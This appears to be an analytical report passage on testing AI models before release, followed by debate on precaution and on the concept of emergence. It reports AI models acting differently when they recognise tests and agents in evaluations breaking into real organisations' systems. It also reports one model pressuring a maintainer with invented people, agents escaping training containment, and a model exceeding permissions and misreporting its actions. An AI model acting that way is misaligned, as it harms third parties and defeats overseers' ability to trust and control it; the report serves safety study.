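A developer who tried each of 1,000 such requests once would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, 100,000 requests would probably include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts, and an attacker who found it would only need to keep repeating it.

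The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation probabilities should follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which forms a straight line on a suitably transformed graph. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

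The main experiment tested several versions of Anthropic's Claude on 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes tried, including test sets of only 100 requests, this fell to 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

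A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean that the real figure is 1 in 100. The forecast is still much better than the rule of three, which would give the developer the same bound whether her riskiest request was close to succeeding or nowhere near it.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether different instructions for a model's role, such as health assistant, would make it choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of five percentage points. However, the tests used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that a model's answers may not match what it does when free to act.

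The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers change their approach once they see how the model responds. It also assumes that the line stays straight, but the researchers checked this only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, and popular models handle billions of requests. The developer must name the behaviour before she can measure its probability, so the method would not have revealed emergent misalignment to someone who had never thought of it.

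### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests can miss some failures even when they are common. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

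The update had gone through two of the methods in the first table, evaluation of the full model and a trial with a small number of users. The standard tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decide a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the test results and the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

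Testing with more users would not have helped much, because the trial relied on ratings, preferences and patterns of use. People often like being agreed with, so sycophancy can raise a model's scores on these measures. The new training had a similar weakness, since it rewarded the model partly for responses that users had given a thumbs-up.

OpenAI's account of the cause also fits step 2 of the argument. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It could have discovered this only by testing the changes together. It did so, but without measuring sycophancy.

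OpenAI says that many people had also begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year before, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Sycophancy matters much more in a conversation about someone's marriage than in one about a spreadsheet. Tests can therefore become less representative as usage changes, even if the tests and the model stay the same.

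### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave differently when it recognises a test, as people do when they know they are being watched. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which records of its own runs came from tests. It identified nearly all the conventional tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, but labelled only a small share of real conversations as tests. Runs made from replayed conversations looked much more like real use than the conventional tests did.

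A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one, so the researchers also checked the model's written reasoning during the tests for signs that it did. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being judged far more often in tests of whether it would deceive or cheat than in real use. This reasoning also seemed to affect its behaviour more often in those tests than in the replayed conversations.

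The problem of models recognising tests may be growing. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

An AI model, unlike a bolt, can behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem, since a developer learns little about real use from even a million clean runs if that is why the model passed them. Replayed conversations help because they contain few clues that the model is being tested. Evidence from inside the network, such as the pattern that OpenAI's researchers linked to emergent misalignment, might also help because it does not depend on the model's answers alone.

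Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model treats a simulated attack as a harmless game, it may do things that it would refuse to do to a real company. According to Eastern Eye, AISI accepted that this might have influenced GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in its simulations, though it still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. So testers who know that a model recognised a test can't assume that its true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the test showed.

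### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic's models mistook real systems for part of a test. Anthropic had hired a firm, Irregular, to provide exercises in which a model breaks into a fictional company's network to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

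The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. In all four runs its reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
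- *An unreleased research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents involved only six runs, but the earliest dated from April, and neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

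AISI had a similar problem the same week. In a comparison of two cyber ranges, it ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

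AISI gave the agents internet access because human attackers have it, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see everything the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended limits, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when the instructions were correct.

GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in a single run, so the other nine runs, out of 43, were Mythos 5's. That is about a fifth, compared with six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. The comparison is rough, because the two organisations ran different tests, and AISI counted unsuccessful attempts while Anthropic reported only cases in which a model got into real systems. But it again shows how much the rate of a behaviour depends on the conditions. AISI's runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages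 with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

These incidents make it hard to decide how realistic a test should be. A test in realistic surroundings gives better evidence, but Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast. A test in artificial surroundings is safer, but its results are harder to generalise from and the model can more easily recognise that it is being tested.

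One proposal is to have a second language model imitate the tools that the model under test uses. When the model under test sends a command, the second model writes the response the real tool would have given. It can consult the original conversation, a copy of the files from that time, and a collection of past responses from real tools. In a test of this method, a judge, also a language model, had to pick the real run from a pair. Without these aids, the judge mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. The test covered only the last turn of each run, so the imitation could still become less realistic over a long task.

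Testers can also contain realistic tests better. AISI is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and looks for gaps by having its strongest models try to break out. Such barriers still need people who respond quickly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

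A system being studied before release can still affect the outside world. A single test run may even be riskier than a single use by a customer, because testers often remove protections that the finished product has. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in all three of its incidents.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing has also kept at least one model from being released to the public. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking with the user, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that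 it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

The conditions for finding this fault were good because it was apparently common enough to show up in an ordinary number of tests, and OpenAI was looking for it. The company had learned of the danger from an accident, the attack on Hugging Face, and then built a test of this kind that caught it in a later model. This is a more modest achievement than discovering an unknown fault in advance, but most useful tests may come about this way.

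In 2025, OpenAI's expert testers warned it about an update to GPT-4o, and it released the update anyway. It later promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when other measurements looked good, and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. But the evidence about Astra was stronger than the testers' vague impression that something was off with GPT-4o, so the case does not show how OpenAI would treat another vague warning.

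After finding the fault, OpenAI still had to work out how to remove it. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks, and the company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Agents are useful largely because they persist, so retraining the model to stop and ask more often could also make it less useful.

It is also hard to tell how much harm a developer prevents by withholding a model. People can compare a released model's behaviour with the forecasts, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, but if the model is never released, nobody finds out whether the tests exaggerated the danger. Failures of testing therefore tend to be better documented than successes, and a count of known incidents will probably make testing look less effective than it is.

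## Whether study should come before release

Step 5 of the argument is that some behaviour developers have not yet seen could do serious or irreversible harm, so learning of it before release is worth the delay. A developer could accept steps 1 to 4 and still reject step 5, because delay has drawbacks and people also learn by using a technology. Regulators debated the same question about medicines, nuclear power and genetically modified crops long before they debated it about AI.

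### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why societies find it hard to steer new technologies. To avoid a harm, people must foresee it while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little about its effects. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

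*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the problems of air pollution or leaded petrol. Once those problems were obvious, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Study before release is an attempt to learn a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. It can only partly succeed, because some effects do not exist until a technology is in wide use. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that effects become evident as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. A laboratory could have measured the exhaust of one car in 1908, but not the smog from millions of them. Similarly, testers can find out whether a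 model flatters people, but they can hardly observe what happens to a society in which many people confide in the model every day.

Collingridge had little faith in prediction and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. With such decisions, a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, does little harm, and can be undone at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite his dilemma without engaging much with his remedies, which also included keeping several technical options open.

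Some AI models are much easier to correct after release than others. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers it controlled, but a company that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. He also thinks that Collingridge exaggerated people's ignorance. Many technologies resemble earlier ones, so in 1990 people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone had predicted those of cars in 1908. A new language model also resembles its predecessor, although GPT-6 Astra's test results show that predictions based on this resemblance can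 be wrong.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows where disagreements about step 5 must lie. Suppose a model has a serious flaw with probability *p*. A study would find the flaw in time with probability *q*, and the developer would then fix it with no further loss. If the flaw reaches the public, it causes a loss *L*. The delay causes a loss *D*, including the benefits that users miss while they wait.

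If the developer releases the model at once, the expected loss is *pL*. If she studies it first, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *D*. Study therefore pays when

*pqL* > *D*

Let *p* be 1 per cent, *q* 50 per cent and *L* 1,000 units. Immediate release then has an expected loss of 10. Study reduces this to 5, so it is worth doing if the delay costs less than 5. Other values give very different answers:

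| Chance of a flaw (*p*) | Chance that study finds it (*q*) | Loss (*L*) | Largest worthwhile delay cost (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1% | 5% | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 50% | 100,000 | 500 |

In the first row, only one study in 200 finds a serious flaw. A company that ran 100 such studies would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding no serious flaw. Its managers might conclude that the studies were a waste of time, even though each one was worth up to 5 units.

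People also disagree about *p*, which counts for as much as *q* in the formula, but they have evidence from earlier models, and few claim that *p* is zero. Disputes about whether to study at all are mostly about *q* and *L*. If study cannot find the dangerous flaws, *q* is close to zero and even a short delay is wasted. If *L* has no upper limit, no finite delay is too long.

The value of *q* for a given study depends on the fault. It is fairly high for common faults that testers have thought to measure and low for rare or unimagined ones. Studying for longer may not raise it. OpenAI could have kept testing the GPT-4o update for months without discovering how much it flattered people, unless somebody had added a test for that.

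### Precaution against ruin

Some losses may have no upper limit. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case for precaution on ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They hold that if an action might ruin society as a whole, its supporters must show with near-certainty that it is safe. Nassim Taleb writes about probability and risk, and his co-author Yaneer Bar-Yam recommended that engineers develop complex systems through competing variants.

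Their first argument is that small risks of ruin add up. If an action carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, taking it once may seem reasonable. The same reasoning then justifies taking it again. After 10,000 repetitions, the chance of ruin is 63 per cent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 per cent.

This assumes that the risk does not shrink with experience. If developers learned enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total chance could never exceed two in 10,000, however many releases there were. But each new model may be more capable than the last, so the risk might grow.

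The second argument is that ruin lasts forever. If we add up the harm over all future time, the total is infinite, and so *pqL* in the formula is infinite for any positive probability. No finite benefit can compensate for that, so study is always worth the delay.

Unless the study is certain to find every flaw, the remaining expected loss, *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, is also infinite, so by this argument the developer should not release the model even after studying it. Taleb and colleagues come close to accepting this. They think that for some complex systems, controlled experiments cannot cover all the possible consequences under real conditions, so assurances of safety are not reliable enough. They propose changing the action so that ruin is no longer a possible outcome. Anyone who wants developers to study a model and then release it has to treat *L* as large but finite, or show that safeguards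 have removed the possibility of ruin.

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle to few technologies. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the possible harm is well studied and mostly local. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed with wild plants. They separate the two cases by asking whether harm could spread through a system's connections, which they think people can answer without knowing what form the harm would take.

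This test is useful for AI systems whose behaviour nobody can derive in advance. A shop's refund agent with access to one customer's orders has few ways to harm anyone else. Agents with internet access and a shared message board have many, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. That attack crossed from one company to another, which is evidence that the systems were connected, but people stopped it within days, so it is not evidence of ruin.

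A calm record is weak evidence that a connected system is safe. Taleb and colleagues point out that economists called the decades before the 2008 financial crisis "the great moderation". Banks were becoming more dependent on one another during those years, and the danger of a collapse that would spread was growing, but the mild statistics didn't show it.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubts about a forecast should make people more cautious. More uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, but extra good outcomes cannot make up for ruin. This is the most direct argument for waiting when behaviour is uncertain, but it works only if ruin was a realistic possibility to begin with. They acknowledge that it hardly matters if uncertainty raises the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰.

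### The risks of waiting

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein had earlier used genetically modified crops to argue against strong precaution. Some people believed these crops could provide cheaper and healthier food in poor countries, so a ban might also lead to deaths. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), he concluded that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

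He gave several examples. Long trials protect patients from unsafe drugs, but other patients go without drugs that would have helped them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Some substitutes for asbestos are also dangerous. Someone who looks at only one of the risks in each case will think the cautious choice is obvious.

Sunstein was criticising strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, which placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. He found weaker versions sensible. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. He wanted regulators to match their response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research,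 stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

On that scale, a study of limited length is a mild measure, so his objection is weaker against prior study than against a ban. It is stronger if developers must keep studying a model until they can prove it is safe, because they may never be able to.

Sunstein's point about inaction also creates a problem for anyone who treats *L* as infinite. A delayed model might have helped prevent a disastrous pandemic, so waiting also carries a small chance of ruin. With infinite losses on both sides, the calculation gives no answer. Taleb and colleagues could reply that natural processes have run for billions of years without ending life on Earth, a record that new technologies lack. This reply is stronger for crops than for AI, because if one company holds back a model, a competitor may release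 a similar one.

A less extreme calculation can include the harms of waiting in *D* without treating *pqL* as a strict limit. Sunstein observes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. People buy insurance for the same reason. A society with similar preferences might accept a delay even if *D* were slightly more than 5 in the example.

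Sunstein later became more open to precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), he argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Delaying a model's release can be such an option. A developer who waits a month can still publish the model's parameters, but cannot take them back once they are published. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since a patient the model might have helped could die in the meantime.

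Sometimes nobody can estimate *p*, but that doesn't settle whether to wait. A regulator could choose the course with the least bad worst case. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an article that mentions AI as a possible application, warns that this rule can go badly wrong when avoiding the worst case is very costly, creates uncertain new risks, or means giving up very large benefits.

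### Trial and error and iterative deployment

Some critics of precaution think people become safer by taking risks. The classic statement of this view is *Searching for Safety* (1988) by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He contrasted anticipation, which is predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which is recovering from errors and learning from them. He thought resilience was usually better. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review in *Reason* magazine, explains that many people in a free society take small risks. Some of them are harmed, but everyone else learns where the hazards are before committing to a response.

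In terms of the calculation, Wildavsky argues that *q* is low, because people who try to foresee every danger miss most of them, and that *L* is small, because people who meet dangers in use can correct their mistakes before the losses grow. If users discover the flaw after it has caused 20 units of damage instead of 1,000, and the developer then removes it, the study is worth 0.1 instead of 5.

Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Taleb and colleagues approve of small changes that engineers test extensively in real use, and credit this approach with the success of the Internet and Wikipedia. Both sides therefore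 accept trial and error where harm stays local and anticipation where it could spread beyond recovery, but they disagree about how many technologies could cause the second kind of harm.

AI companies call their form of trial and error iterative deployment. They release a system in stages and correct it based on what they learn. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that it favoured "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It argued that gradual releases give people and institutions time to adapt, but said it would change its plans if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

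The GPT-4o update supports releasing a model and learning from how people use it, because use revealed a fault that testing had missed. But finding the fault this way exposed the first users to it.

Trial and error works only if somebody notices the error. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins about three months after the earliest one, and the first two victims it contacted had not noticed being broken into. If a fault can stay hidden that long, a staged release may reach its last stage before anyone has learned from the first stage.

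Developers can combine the two approaches by studying a model for faults whose effects would be hard to reverse, then releasing it to a few users to find the rest. OpenAI does both, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its internal tests found. The practical disagreement is about which faults to study before the limited release and how much evidence a developer needs to go ahead with it.

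### Early action and changing rules

Kolt and colleagues suggest how governments could act on partial evidence. They want regulators to be able to intervene early and on a large scale, to adapt their rules as conditions change, and to use risk thresholds that suit complex systems.

Suppose many financial firms use the same automated trading tool, and it has a serious weakness. If the number of affected firms doubles every week, it will be 16 times as high after a four-week wait for clearer evidence, while four weeks of extra safeguards cost roughly four times as much as one week. Kolt and colleagues therefore think cost-benefit analysis can support precaution. The advantage of acting early disappears if the problem spreads slowly or stays within one firm.

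A regulator who inspected the firms one at a time would also be too slow. Kolt and colleagues accept that automated oversight may be necessary, despite its risks. METR faced one of those risks when it had to rely on a model involved in the Hugging Face attack to help investigate the attack.

Kolt and colleagues suggest environmental management as a model for rules that adapt, because officials in that field revise their measures as they learn how an ecosystem responds. Some AI rules already allow for revision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes its voluntary framework as a "living document", and the European Union can amend certain provisions of its AI Act without rewriting the whole law. But it is unclear what information would lead the EU to change its list of high-risk systems. Kolt and colleagues do not necessarily see this as a defect, because rules that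 try to cover every contingency tend to fail in complex systems. The drawback of open-ended rules is that they also give regulators the discretion to do nothing.

Kolt and colleagues base their risk thresholds on what Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Regulators would act on incomplete findings when a risk could spread quickly, and could demand more evidence when it could not. They would give central weight to how closely an AI system is connected to other systems. A faulty model that controls wastewater treatment, for instance, could harm people and marine life far beyond the plant. The proposal gives no numerical threshold and leaves particular settings to future work, so a regulator could not yet apply it directly.

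Companies also respond to rules. According to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, they may split up or relabel a system to stay below a regulatory threshold, which moves the harm somewhere less visible. The paper recommends that governments simulate a policy before adopting it, which extends the case for prior study to regulation. A rule that required study only before public release could have a similar effect, because a company might keep its most capable model for internal use, where the rule would not apply.

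### Duties and promises in late 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making prior study a legal duty. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice adds that developers should report a model's risks to the EU's AI Office, normally before putting it on the market. But developers do not need the office's permission to release a model. The Act also has separate requirements for high-risk uses of AI, which the EU has postponed until December 2027 and August 2028.

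Kolt and colleagues criticise the Act for defining systemic risk through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", which they think largely ignores harms that arise unpredictably and cascade from one system to another. The full definition is somewhat broader than their criticism suggests, since it also covers models whose reach gives them a significant impact on the EU market, and it refers to effects that can spread at scale. Still, a developer could comply by studying known dangers thoroughly, without ever looking for behaviour like emergent misalignment, which hardly anyone had foreseen. Lawmakers could require developers to search for unfamiliar behaviour, as OpenAI does when it replays old conversations, even though developers can't predict everything they will find.

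Company promises can change more easily than laws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, once included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies on published plans for safety work and reports on risk.

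The calculation helps explain why a company might make this change. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a competitor will release a model with the same flaw and cause the same loss anyway. The expected benefit of one company's study then falls from 5 to 1, but that company still bears the whole cost of the delay. If a rule made every developer wait, the benefit would return to 5. This supports common rules more than it supports skipping the study, although a company acting alone may feel it has little choice.

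In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before continuing to train a frontier model, one at the limit of what is currently possible. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose in particular conditions. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants and railways. The proposal moves the required study from deployment to training.

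Events that summer had shown that waiting until deployment can be too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and another agent reached a public chatbot during training on 20 September. A rule about release would not have prevented either incident, because the agents had not been released. Step 5 as written has the same gap, since it rests on the assumption that harm begins when a system goes into use.

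Studying a model partway through training raises the problem Collingridge described, because developers can change the model relatively easily but have less of the final system to examine. Its behaviour may also change before training ends. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over a single training run, so a safety case made at the start of that run would soon have been out of date. Developers would have to update the safety case as training went on, and each pause to do so would leave expensive computers idle or doing other work.

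A safety case for training also can't rest mainly on tests of the finished model, because that model doesn't exist yet. It has to rely more on containment, which means showing that the barriers around the model will hold whatever the model tries to do. This doesn't require predicting the model's behaviour, but the barriers need testing against capable agents, like those that quickly got round OpenAI's repairs to their shared server.

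## Whether the concerns are dismissed as unfounded

European law now requires developers of the largest AI models to evaluate them for serious risks, so lawmakers evidently take some worries about AI's behaviour seriously. Yet people who warn that AI may behave unpredictably have long complained that others dismiss such concerns as unfounded. The complaint could refer to any of four responses:

- *Ignoring the concern*, so that nobody considers whether it is right.
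- *Ridiculing it*, or the person who raises it.
- *Rejecting it with reasons*, which its supporters can then answer.
- *Accepting it but acting otherwise*, for example because a competitor will not wait.

Someone who ignores a concern may never have heard of it, and a company that accepts a concern but acts against it does not think it unfounded. Only people who ridicule a concern or give reasons for rejecting it are dismissing it as unfounded, and giving reasons for rejecting it is a normal part of debate.

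### How people answered Loosemore

In September 2005, Loosemore asked the members of the SL4 mailing list to take his points about complex systems seriously. He objected to having them "dismissed out of hand" by people who scorned the whole field.

The message Loosemore was answering only partly fits that description. In it, Yudkowsky said he was "quite open to the possibility" that he would study complexity theory and then regret not having done so sooner. He said his time for study was limited and asked for one useful result to justify putting the subject first. But after checking which books Loosemore knew, he also told Loosemore that he was "not a complete waste of time". Loosemore had already accused Yudkowsky of "wilful, studied ignorance".

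The next day Loosemore protested that Yudkowsky had called the complexity argument "proud ignorance", and said he would ignore further posts that missed his basic point. By then each man thought the other was refusing to listen. Two weeks later Michael Wilson said he would stop criticising the position Loosemore was defending, because the debate had passed the point of diminishing returns. But he explained again why he wanted an AI's goals to be predictable, and in October he answered Loosemore's proposal point by point.

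Relations broke down in August 2006 over a different subject, the conjunction fallacy. In a well-known experiment, psychologists describe a woman called Linda who cares deeply about social justice, then ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the feminist bank teller. This cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Loosemore suggested that people hear the plain "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Yudkowsky replied that this was an old hypothesis and experiments had refuted it many times.

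As the quarrel grew, Yudkowsky banned Loosemore from the list and accused him of claiming expertise he did not have. Loosemore denied this, and said the ban came just after he had offered to let an outside expert settle the dispute. Years later Yudkowsky was still calling him a "permanent idiot" in public. This is evidence of hostility, but it does not show that Yudkowsky had rejected the complexity argument without considering it, because their quarrel was about something else.

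Loosemore wrote in 2008 that people who heard his argument went beyond disagreeing and called him a fraud or a crackpot. Yet Ed Porter had debated particular AI programs with him on the AGI mailing list. Messages there often combined ridicule with reasoned argument. One mocked Loosemore as a "grand puba", but also called some of his posts insightful and discussed how the brain might keep its complexity under control.

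People sometimes simply dismissed Loosemore's concerns. When someone online answered him with little more than "No", he pointed out that he had argued his case in two published papers. He added that "a voice of sanity" could hardly expect a hearing there.

By 2012 Loosemore's complaint had grown, and he accused the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, of ruthlessly suppressing dissent. He posted this under a long critique of the institute by Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Readers pointed out that the forum's members had voted the critique up heavily, which they would hardly have done if they suppressed all criticism. Loosemore answered that the institute wanted Karnofsky's money. That might explain why its staff were polite, but many of the voters had no connection with the institute.

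Loosemore could therefore fairly complain of ridicule, but not that nobody had considered his argument. These exchanges also come from a few mailing lists and forums, which makes them a poor sample of AI researchers. Most researchers probably never heard of his argument, so their silence is not evidence of what they would have thought of it.

### "The Futility of Emergence"

The best-argued rejection is Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence*, published in August 2007, which compared emergence to two discredited ideas. Chemists once explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and biologists once explained life by a vital force. Yudkowsky thought people used "emergence" in the same way, as a name for something they could not explain.

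He began with the usual definition, that emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of many simpler elements. This fits everything in the universe larger than a quark, so it hardly distinguishes one thing from another. He thought that answering "it's an emergent phenomenon" when someone asks why the stock market crashed was no more informative than answering that it is not a quark.

Yudkowsky had no objection to the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. Chemistry, for example, emerges from the interactions of atoms, and physicists have a detailed, testable theory of those interactions. He objected to people who stop at the word itself. Saying that intelligence is emergent gives listeners no new predictions and no model whose parts they could adjust to see what would change. They understand intelligence no better than before, but they may feel they have explained it and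 stop looking.

He proposed two tests. The first is to delete the word "emergent" and see whether the sentence loses anything. "Intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Intelligence is a product of neurons firing", which seems to lose nothing. The second is to replace "emergent" with "magical". If the new sentence leads to exactly the same predictions, "emergent" explained nothing.

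Yudkowsky did not name anyone who had made this mistake, so some readers suspected him of attacking a position that nobody held, but examples are not hard to find. Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on emergence, described it in an interview as "something magical that happens in certain systems", although he may have meant this loosely and went on to discuss how ant colonies work. A commenter in *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence*, a later discussion of the essay, found a more serious case in the textbook *Foundations of Neuroeconomics*. Its introduction uses emergence as a reason to expect no explanation, suggesting that some psychological phenomena may be impossible to reduce to lower-level science because they are emergent.

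The criticism also applies to some recent work on AI. The name "emergent misalignment" did not explain anything. OpenAI's researchers later found an internal pattern that came closer to an explanation, because adjusting it changed the model's answers.

### Emergence as a classification

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, defends the word "emergence". DragonGod defines a property of a whole as emergent if it arises from the interaction of the parts and no part has it to any degree. Mass is not emergent, because elementary particles have mass too. The claim that consciousness is emergent would be false if single neurons turned out to be slightly conscious.

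DragonGod compared "emergent" to "recursive", a word for procedures that solve a problem by applying themselves to smaller versions of it. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by picking one item, dividing the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and then sorting each group the same way. Someone who knows only that quicksort is recursive could not write the program, but she would know to look for the step that applies it to smaller versions of the problem. Deleting "recursive" from the sentence "quicksort is a recursive algorithm" would therefore remove information.

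One commenter replied that the definition covers far too much. No part of a human brain weighs more than a kilogram, so weighing more than a kilogram would be an emergent property of the brain, as being fit to live in would be of a house. People don't normally use the word for such ordinary cases. Defenders can exclude them by requiring the new property to be "radically novel" or of a different kind, but then the definition is vague again. If the claim about consciousness means only that brains are conscious and neurons are not, most people already knew that.

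Another commenter defended the idea with the example of building a computer from parts. A faster processor does not help if it has the wrong socket for the circuit board. Whether the machine will run Windows therefore depends on how the parts fit together, and a buyer who considers each part separately may waste her money. The first commenter agreed that such interactions matter but doubted that anyone needs the concept of emergence to see this.

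Yudkowsky noticed in 2009 that people kept telling him "emergence" had a useful meaning, but the meaning was different every time. He thought they should drop the word and say what they meant, as he would want two theologians to do with "God". This is a fair objection to DragonGod's comparison, because programmers agree on what "recursive" means.

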